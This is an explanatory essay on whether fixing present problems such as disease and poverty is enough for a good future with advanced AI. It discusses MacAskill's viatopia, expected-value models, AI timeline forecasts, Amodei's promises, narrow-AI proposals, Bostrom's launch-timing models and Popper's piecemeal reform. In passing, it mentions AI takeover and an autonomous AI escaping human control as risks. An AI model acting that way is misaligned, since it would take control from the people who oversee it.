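# Whether solving present problems is enough for a good long-term future with advanced AI

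## What does it mean to ask whether solving present problems is enough?

Suppose AI systems have cured most diseases and ended poverty. Energy is cheap, there are no large wars, and most people live longer and more comfortably than the rich did in 2026. Is anything important left to decide? One reasonable answer is no, because these were the problems that mattered, and what people do with their health and money is up to them. Another is that a good deal is left, including who controls the AI systems, whether some of those systems have interests that count morally, and who may use the resources of other planets and stars.

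The question is what a society should aim at beyond solving its present problems, the harms that people widely recognise today: disease, poverty, war, climate damage and the harm that AI already does. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about the answer, and their disagreement has become practical because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "grand challenges" that very fast AI progress would bring. The list has no heading for disease or poverty, but it has headings for AI takeover, concentrated power, the lock-in of values (their becoming very hard to change for a very long time), digital minds, the governance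 of space and, more surprisingly, abundance.

### A method and a goal

Solving present problems could be enough as a method or as a goal. It is enough as a method if a society can do well by fixing its most urgent problem and then moving on to the next, without any overall picture of where it is heading. It is enough as a goal if a society that had fixed today's problems could reasonably stop there. People often hold both views, but a person can accept either one and reject the other.

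A reformer might accept solving present problems as a method but reject a world without today's problems as the final goal. She knows that earlier lists of urgent problems had large gaps. Most people since the rise of farming have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and MacAskill points out in *Better Futures* (2025) that the wrong was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. She expects today's list to have gaps too, and she expects people to find them by continuing to solve the problems they recognize. She thinks that once today's problems are solved, people will have a new list to work on.

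An official might be entirely content with a world free of disease, poverty and war, but doubt that anyone can get there by solving one problem at a time. Speeding up AI might be the quickest route to new cures, for example, but it might also raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. He wants a plan that covers all the problems together instead.

The two claims also require different evidence. Whether the method works depends largely on facts about societies, such as how soon they notice their mistakes and whether they can still reverse them. But a record of successful reforms couldn't settle whether the goal is good enough, because that is mostly a question of value.

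MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse describe the most attractive form of this goal, which they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. If even this world would fall far short of what was possible, so would the more modest worlds people usually imagine when they talk about fixing today's problems.

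### Protopianism, utopianism and viatopia

MacAskill compared three attitudes to the future in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay of that January.

Protopianism is the view that society should solve its most urgent problems one by one, without aiming for an overall end state. The name comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly. The philosopher Karl Popper defended an earlier form of the view, which he called "piecemeal engineering".

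Utopianism is the view that society should work out an ideal end state and aim at it. MacAskill thinks it has a bad record, because people in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would be, and their descendants have found their errors obvious.

MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate stage in which society is on course for a near-best future but doesn't yet have to know what that future would look like. He compares aiming for it to being a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

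Protopianism is a claim only about method. A protopian can agree that a world without today's problems would still be a poor place to stop, so an argument against stopping there does not refute protopianism. MacAskill objects to the method. In a note to the newsletter version of Forethought's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he likens protopianism to "hill-climbing", a search procedure that takes any small step upwards and never works out which hill is the highest. He thinks there is a lot to be said for it in general, but he worries about the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would come at once and society would need some way to rank them.

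### When very advanced AI might arrive

How pressing the question is depends partly on when advanced AI will arrive, and in November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates sharply closer. They were responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded five days later, on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers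 deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's figures was below 4%. If they are right, most of the people who will decide what advanced AI is for are already in their jobs and have little time left to think about it.

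Others draw weaker conclusions from the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that the further step to superintelligence may have to wait for data from other fields. He also doubts that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work as much as 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, which he finds hard to believe. Outsiders can do little to settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

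Other forecasts put artificial general intelligence much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and skilled forecasters in April and May 2026, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives their median date as 2050. The panel defined it strictly, as AI that outdoes top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. But the survey came before METR's report, and forecasters of this kind have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, did worse than AI experts, who also expected too little.

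How fast advanced AI changes society may matter more here than when it arrives. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that those technologies took decades to change how people live. By contrast, many who expect superintelligence soon also expect something like a century of technological progress within a decade. The piecemeal method depends on having time to notice and correct one mistake before the next, and a society that changes over decades has that time.

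### A scale for the value of futures

Anyone who says that a future is "good enough", or that it falls far short, needs a way to measure the gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a scale on which extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. Extinction here means that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They set a best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so it is extraordinarily lucky but still possible.

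Every other future is valued by comparing a guarantee of it with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. Its value is the *p* at which the guarantee and the gamble are equally good. A future is worth 0.5, for example, if a guarantee of it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is close to the best that could happen might consider the two equally good only when *p* is 95%, and so value that world at 0.95. Someone who thinks it misses most of what matters might consider them equal at 20%, and so value it at 0.2. MacAskill and Moorhouse call futures above 0.5 "mostly great" and futures above 0.9 "near-best", or eutopias.

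A low score does not make a future bad. A world worth 0.1 could be wonderful by any standard that people now apply, and the number is low only in relation to what was possible. Nor does the scale instruct anyone to gamble. If a guaranteed future is worth 0.5, then a 60–40 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is the more valuable prospect, yet a person can accept that and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on everyone else's behalf. (Some ethical views reject the scale altogether, for instance because they deny that one can rank every pair of futures.)

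### Surviving and flourishing

The scale makes it possible to compare two ways in which the future could go wrong: humanity might not survive, or it might survive and make little of its chances. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) contains a simple model for this. It starts from the expected value of the future, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

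EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future given no survival)

"Survival" here means that nothing happens this century that all but guarantees a future worth about 0. Extinction would count as a failure to survive, and so would a permanent loss of human control to AI if it led to a future of almost no value. The last term is therefore close to 0 and drops out. Forethought also assumes that nobody today can affect the chance of surviving later centuries, so that this chance is the same for every option and makes no difference to the comparison. What remains is a product of two numbers:

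EV(future) ≈ S × F

S, for surviving, is the probability of getting through this century. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity does.

MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, given survival, achieves 10% of what it could. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. On these numbers, raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction and every comparable catastrophe.

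The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. In the table below, the first four rows use MacAskill's and Forethought's inputs, and the last applies the same formula to an optimist's view that futures in which humanity survives are nearly always excellent.

| Chance of survival (S) | Value given survival (F) | Cost of risks to survival | Cost of falling short | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
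| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The two losses are equal when F equals S. If the chance of survival is 80%, falling short is the larger problem only if surviving futures achieve, on average, less than 80% of what they could. It is 36 times larger only if they achieve about 10%. MacAskill can cite surveys of AI researchers and forecasting exercises for the 80%, but the 10% is an assumption. He and Moorhouse defend a similar figure with philosophical arguments, and whether they are right is one of the main questions in deciding if solving present problems is enough.

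F is also an average over every future in which humanity survives, including dictatorships. It could be as low as 10% either because common-sense utopia is worth little or because it is worth a lot but rarely happens. Only the first explanation would count against aiming for a world with today's problems fixed. MacAskill does think this goal may fall far short. He writes that the gap between the present world and common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between common-sense utopia and the best feasible futures.

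Even a correct ratio of 36 would not show where people should put their effort, because they may be unable to do much about a huge problem. Forethought says its own case is most likely to fail on this point. Work on new subjects such as the rights of digital minds could take years to have any effect, and Forethought judged in August 2025 that such work looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away. On the AI Futures Project's dates, it is probably less than three years away.

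## What do AI developers promise to fix, and could AI be limited to that?

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly describe a good outcome as a list of solved problems, with disease at the top. The most detailed account is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He considers what could happen to physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory equipment and people.

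### How AI would speed up biology

Amodei does not expect such AI to solve everything at once. Cells grow at their own speed, data is often missing, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. So for each problem, he asks how much being smarter would help.

He thinks it would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress there comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits progress. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many in parallel. He guesses that AI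 could make them ten times as fast, fitting 50–100 years of progress into 5–10. He is very sceptical that it could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The argument requires AI that does a biologist's whole job. Amodei describes AI that would choose the experiments, tell people or robots how to run them, and invent new methods. He stresses that he does not mean a tool for analysing data.

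He expects this to bring reliable prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, and perhaps a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He also thinks people might live to 150 and spend more of their lives in states such as creative inspiration or meditative peace. That goes well beyond fixing present problems, and he says people need an inspiring vision as well as "a plan to fight fires".

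Outside biology he is less confident. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in the same period. He warns that corruption and weak institutions could prevent this. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, since it makes propaganda and surveillance much easier. He proposes that democracies gain a lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that support them.

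### What the promise leaves open

Amodei isn't very worried that AI will deprive people of meaning. He points out that people already enjoy games and sports that others are better at, and he thinks they find meaning mostly in their relationships. He finds it harder to say how people would earn a living once AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply. He thinks a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, but that nobody has yet described a good replacement for the present economy.

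Amodei's later essays fill in some of this. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes wage insurance, incentives to keep staff and, if necessary, long-term income support. It says that purpose and agency ultimately matter more than income, but that policy can only give society time to work them out. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, behind the Chinese government, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. The companies have the computers and the expertise, and some of them are in daily contact with hundreds of millions of people. The most detailed promise of a better world therefore leaves two large questions unanswered, how people will live and who will be in charge, and AI would make both harder.

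Other leaders have said less, but along similar lines. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on Earth. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he added that developers should first work out how to make AI do what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. Elon Musk predicted in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years.

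By September 2026 the same people were talking about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, but wants its capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The companies' promises may be true even if they profit from making them, but the financial incentive is a good reason to look at results.

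### What AI has done for patients so far

Medicine is a fair place to look, because it is where the developers are most confident.

Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose a target protein for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule that acts on that protein. This took about 18 months, and the company announced its candidate drug in February 2021. The main evidence on patients came more than four years later, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025). In the trial, 71 patients received either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than at the start, while patients on the placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. Both groups had fewer than 20 people, so the true benefit could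 be much smaller or larger.

AI shortened the laboratory work here, but testing still took years. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes 7–8 years to get through American or European regulation. Unless the system changes, he expects AI to overload it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, or simulated control groups in place of some volunteers. More effective drugs would also help, because a small trial can detect a large effect. Treatments for ageing are harder to test because ageing takes decades, so researchers would need early biological signs that reliably predict who will live longer.

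Breast cancer screening has moved faster. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With it, the AI chose which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. The team reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. In January 2026 they reported that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer found between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but the result is good evidence that reducing radiologists' work did not make screening much worse. Nobody yet knows whether using AI this way saves lives, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

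In poorer countries, staff and money matter more. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an OpenAI model that checked their notes and warned them of likely mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those clinicians. Their patients did not report significantly better recoveries. The clinicians ignored many warnings at first, and the clinics had to coach them to use the system.

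Malaria shows that scientific success is not enough to end a disease. The World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, although bed nets, effective drugs and two vaccines already existed. Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion fighting it, less than half of the target. AI might still help by producing a single-dose vaccine, which would be much easier to deliver, but someone would have to pay for it.

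None of these systems resembled Amodei's millions of virtual biologists, so the results don't test his claims about them. But the results do show that fairly specialised AI is already useful in medicine.

### Proposals to build only the useful tools

If specialised AI can do much of this work, perhaps nobody needs to build the more dangerous kind. Anthony Aguirre makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.

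Aguirre would forbid AI that combines high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy. He worries that such a system could replace people in all areas and escape their control. He would keep systems that lack at least one of these properties, such as AlphaFold and driverless cars, and develop them much further. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it does only that and does not act by itself. A driverless car acts by itself but only drives. Governments would enforce the ban partly by capping computing power, at 10^27 operations to train a system and 10^20 operations per second to run it. Developers whose systems came close to the forbidden combination would also face strict legal liability for harm.

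Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed something looser in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants very capable systems for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and rejects AI with unlimited scope and high autonomy. His best example is a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books managed about 20%. Although he calls this superintelligence, such a system would far exceed experts in only one field. He also wants an AI companion for everyone, which would not be a narrow tool. His proposal describes what Microsoft should build, so it would not stop other developers from building AI without these limits.

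Aguirre's ban would cover the system on which Amodei bases his forecast. Amodei's virtual biologist chooses its own experiments, works for weeks without help and is also brilliant at mathematics and engineering, so it has all three forbidden properties. A society that accepted the ban would have to hope that human scientists using better versions of AlphaFold could find most of the same cures at an acceptable speed.

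### Bostrom's argument against a long wait

The acceptable speed of AI development depends on what people would lose by waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure ageing as well as disease. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might be fatal, but who will die of the disease without it. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, not those of future generations or digital minds.

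His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%. The test also uses only an average, so a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would pass it, though hardly anyone would accept such a launch.

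In Bostrom's next model, people can delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But each person in the model also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would probably have succeeded. That loss is also about two points, so there is little reason to wait. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains five points and loses little more than one, so a long delay is worthwhile.

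*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

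Waiting achieves little when safety improves very slowly, and the work is soon done when safety improves quickly. Delays are therefore longest when safety improves at a moderate rate or the starting risk is extreme.

These delays are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people die in the near future. It uses a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. In reality, most people are young enough to face a much lower chance now and a higher one later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Using that rate in his formula lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to roughly a decade. People should then wait to launch until the risk has fallen to roughly 6%, rather than the 19% or so implied by the original assumptions.

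Preferences about time also greatly affect how long a wait is justified. If people care 3% less about each successive year, a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years, compared with no wait if they value all years equally. Bostrom also considers the possibility that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer, which favours an earlier launch.

In a more realistic version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before using the system widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion depends on the burst of progress he assumes and on developers actually stopping at the most profitable moment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building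 AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. Bostrom's models treat the speed of safety progress as an input, but in practice companies and governments are choosing it.

People also have different interests in the timing. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best delay even shorter. But the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

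### Whether a limit could last

People who like Aguirre's goal may still doubt that a world where AI cures cancer and changes nothing else would be stable, because the cures themselves would change a lot. If people lived to 150, for instance, pensions, careers and inheritance would need new rules, and so might the tenure of judges and dictators.

AI is hard to limit to medical research because the skills required are useful for almost everything else. A system that can plan experiments, write the software and learn from its failures could do much the same for weapons or AI research. Developers could restrict what the system does for its users, but someone who stole it or removed the restrictions could still use those abilities. Truly narrow tools, such as AlphaFold, avoid this problem and can be very valuable. Amodei treats AlphaFold as a sign of what more general AI could do across biology,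 whereas Aguirre could treat it as a sign that general AI is unnecessary. One success in an area with unusually good data is not enough to decide between them.

Competition is the other source of instability. A company or country that kept to narrow tools might fall behind one that did not, and Amodei warns that refusing to build powerful AI may leave it to authoritarian governments. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and if algorithms and chips kept improving meanwhile, progress could be explosive once the pause ended. Strict worldwide enforcement would prevent some of this, but he fears it could lead to a permanent ban or even a global tyranny. Aguirre argues that advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips from very few manufacturers, so governments can count and control the chips. This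 is plausible for today's largest projects, but it will become less so if better algorithms let developers build the same system with far fewer chips. A cap on computing power would then have to keep falling.

If AI could be limited to narrow tools, Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence quickly would still apply to people now alive, but its strength would depend on what those tools achieved. He accepts that specialised AI might produce treatments for ageing, although he expects large falls in death rates to take time because of clinical trials. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, because that delay would expose them to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does today. In one of his scenarios, with a starting risk of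 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds, and to 14.9 if people also discount the future at half the rate.

Counting future generations would change the answer much more. If the risk of extinction is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic model recommends launching at once, because waiting a year removes only half a percentage point of risk, while some people who might have lived for centuries die in the meantime. Those deaths, though terrible, would not end humanity as extinction would. Anyone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future should therefore be glad to wait a year for that half point, and probably many more years after that, provided waiting does not create other dangers of similar size. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view.

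## What is the case for keeping to present problems?

Giving so much weight to future generations makes many people uneasy, because a large enough future seems to justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to this kind of reasoning in politics, and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) is still the best-known case for working on present problems instead.

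Popper was answering an argument that he found attractive and dangerous. He also described it in *Ideal and reality in society* (Popper, 1940), a lecture with much of the same wording. The argument is roughly that acting rationally means having an aim, and that smaller aims are worth pursuing only if they lead to the ultimate one. On this view, a politician should work out the ideal society, at least in outline, before doing anything else.

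His own advice was to find and fight the greatest and most urgent evils. A reformer can do this with or without an ideal society in mind.

### Agreeing about evils

Popper thought that people could agree much more easily about what is wrong than about what would be ideal. People who suffer can judge their own situation, and others can hardly claim that they would like to change places with them. Nobody has lived in the ideal society, so nobody can report on it. In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, Popper adds that people cannot use science to choose between ultimate ends. Those who are certain of different ideals may therefore be unable to settle their disagreement by argument, and then each side has to win the others over or crush them. A campaign against an epidemic rarely leads to this kind of conflict.

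People can agree that something is bad and still disagree about how to fix it. Almost everyone wants less poverty, but people have argued for generations about taxes and welfare.

It is also hard to agree on whose suffering counts, so the premise works best for human beings who already have a say. Popper's test would have shown that slavery was wrong, because slaveholders did not want to change places with their slaves, but few of those in power applied it. The test is even harder to apply to animals, which cannot describe their lives, or to AI systems, which can produce a description whether or not they feel anything.

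Popper's list included harm that had not yet happened. Early in the 1947 address he raised the possibility that the war's new weapons would destroy civilisation, and he thought an international court and police force could prevent aggression between countries. Someone who keeps to present problems in his sense can therefore work on preventing an AI catastrophe. But it is harder for people to agree about such a catastrophe than about hunger, because nobody has experienced one.

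### Testing and undoing small reforms

Popper's typical reform was a new set of rules for a single institution, such as health insurance or the schools. If a change of that size goes wrong, the damage is limited and officials can reverse it. They can also tell what caused the trouble, which would be almost impossible if they had changed everything at once. Popper argued that nobody has as much experience designing societies as engineers have designing machines. An engineer can design an entire factory on paper, but only because earlier engineers built simpler machines, made mistakes and corrected them.

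This is the strongest part of his case, and the Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening is a good example of the method. The researchers changed one procedure, kept a comparison group, and could have gone back to having two radiologists read each mammogram at any time.

But some small steps can't be reversed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back once other people have copied them. Another difficulty is that reforms take time to work, as Leão (2015) points out in *Into the Practical Application of Piecemeal Social Engineering*. The problem may get worse in the meantime, which tempts governments to intervene more before they know whether the first measure works.

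Popper's premise also counts against the AI companies' plans, even though their promises are mostly about present problems. He advised fighting disease "by direct means", such as building hospitals and medical schools. Building superintelligence to cure disease is very indirect, and it would bring what he objected to most, "very sweeping changes whose practical consequences are hard to calculate". The companies are not utopians in his sense, because they have no blueprint for society, but lacking one would not make the change any easier to test or undo. A protopian who takes Popper seriously should probably prefer the narrow tools that Aguirre recommends.

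### Power and criticism

Rebuilding a whole society takes a long time and upsets a lot of people. Popper thought it would require strong central rule by a few, who would have to ignore complaints to get anything done. They would suppress reasonable objections along with unreasonable ones, and so lose their means of finding out whether the plan was working. Ideals also change over the decades, and unless people are stopped from changing their minds, a new ruler may want something different and the earlier sacrifices will have been for nothing.

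In the Soviet Union, for example, Stalin's government began forcing peasants into collective farms in 1929 as part of a plan to remake the whole economy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, farm output fell steeply and some 10 million people died, partly from starvation and partly because the authorities killed peasants who would not comply. When the 1937 census found millions fewer people than the leadership expected, the government suppressed the results and arrested the statisticians responsible, losing one of its few ways of learning what its policies had done.

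Later failures of Soviet planning were milder and had more to do with planners' lack of knowledge. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, recalls Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 complaint that sofas kept getting bigger and chandeliers heavier. The planners measured success by how much raw material factories used, so the factories used more.

One case cannot show that every large design would end this way. The Soviet government was already a dictatorship when collectivisation began, so it is hard to separate the plan's effects from the regime's. Popper also had trouble telling which projects were utopian. While writing the book, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this partly by his sympathy for the Russian revolution at the time, and the wider world did not yet know how bad conditions had been.

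Alexander, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, also finds a gap in the argument about knowledge. Popper wrote that planners *cannot* know enough to rebuild a society, but his only reason was that they had too little experience, and they might gain more. Alexander thinks Popper was right anyway, because planners tried repeatedly and failed.

Superintelligence might make planning a society more workable, since it could perhaps predict the effects of a policy far better than any Soviet planner. But it would not settle which society people should want, and it could make concentrated power more dangerous. Alexander observes that few societies have an army large enough to force a policy on citizens who all resist it. A government with AI soldiers and police would need far fewer people to obey its orders.

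### The claims of people now alive

Popper's remaining premise is the moral claim that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He reasoned that every generation is a stage on the way to a later one, so if that justified sacrificing the present generation, it would also justify sacrificing each of its successors, and the promised happiness would never arrive. He also held the separate and more disputed view that relieving misery has a stronger moral claim than increasing happiness.

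This is a good argument against starving people for the sake of a promised paradise, but it has less force against ordinary sacrifices. Parents save for their children, and taxpayers fund research that will mostly help people not yet born, and hardly anyone would call that sacrificing a generation. Popper's premise rules out inflicting misery, but it doesn't settle how much comfort people should give up to reduce a risk to their descendants.

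The premise also protects later generations from the present one. Popper wrote that all generations have an equal right to consideration, although the most immediate duties are to this generation and the next. Suppose people now alive launched superintelligence early to save themselves from ageing, and it caused extinction. They would have sacrificed every later generation to their own interests. (Some philosophers would disagree, on the ground that nobody can wrong people who never exist.)

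### Doing without a final goal

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can rank two options without knowing the best one. For example, nobody needs to know that Everest is higher than both Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley to find out which of the two is higher. This answers an objection that a utopian could raise even after accepting much of the above, that without an ultimate aim nobody can tell whether a reform counts as progress.

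Knowing the best option may not even help people choose among the others. Sen imagines someone who likes red wine best, white wine second and a mixture of the two least, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. Similarly, a society that copied half the features of an ideal one might be worse than a society that copied none. Sen's argument shows that people can make improvements without an ideal. But the philosopher Gerald Gaus replied that a series of improvements may still lead away from the best outcome.

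The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials could start from an ideal even if they wanted to. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official making policy on inflation. In theory, the official would list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how much of one to trade for another, and then compare every possible policy, including abolishing all prices and markets. No official has the time or knowledge for this. In practice, Lindblom thought, officials pick a simple goal such as keeping prices level, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and adjust the choice later.

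Popper recommended small steps mainly because they are safer. Lindblom added that people often discover what they value by choosing between particular policies, so they cannot rank their values beforehand. They can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. An employers' group might support free childcare because it wants more workers, and a women's group because it wants equality.

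Officials who consider so little at a time may miss something important. *Assessing incrementalism* summarises Lindblom's answer, which was that every important interest has a watchdog, a group that looks out for it. As these groups bargain and object, they can together take account of more than any single planner would. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. His claim about watchdogs seems to merit less confidence, because banks and trade unions have them but people who will live in the 23rd century mostly do not. Neither do digital beings, minds that run on computers and whose welfare might matter morally.

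Kelly (2014), who gave protopia its name, argues in *The Technium* that every new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, and that most of today's problems came from earlier technologies. But each new technology also gives people a choice they did not have before, and he thinks this tips the balance very slightly towards good. Even a gain of 1% a year would compound, leaving society 2.7 times as well off after a century.

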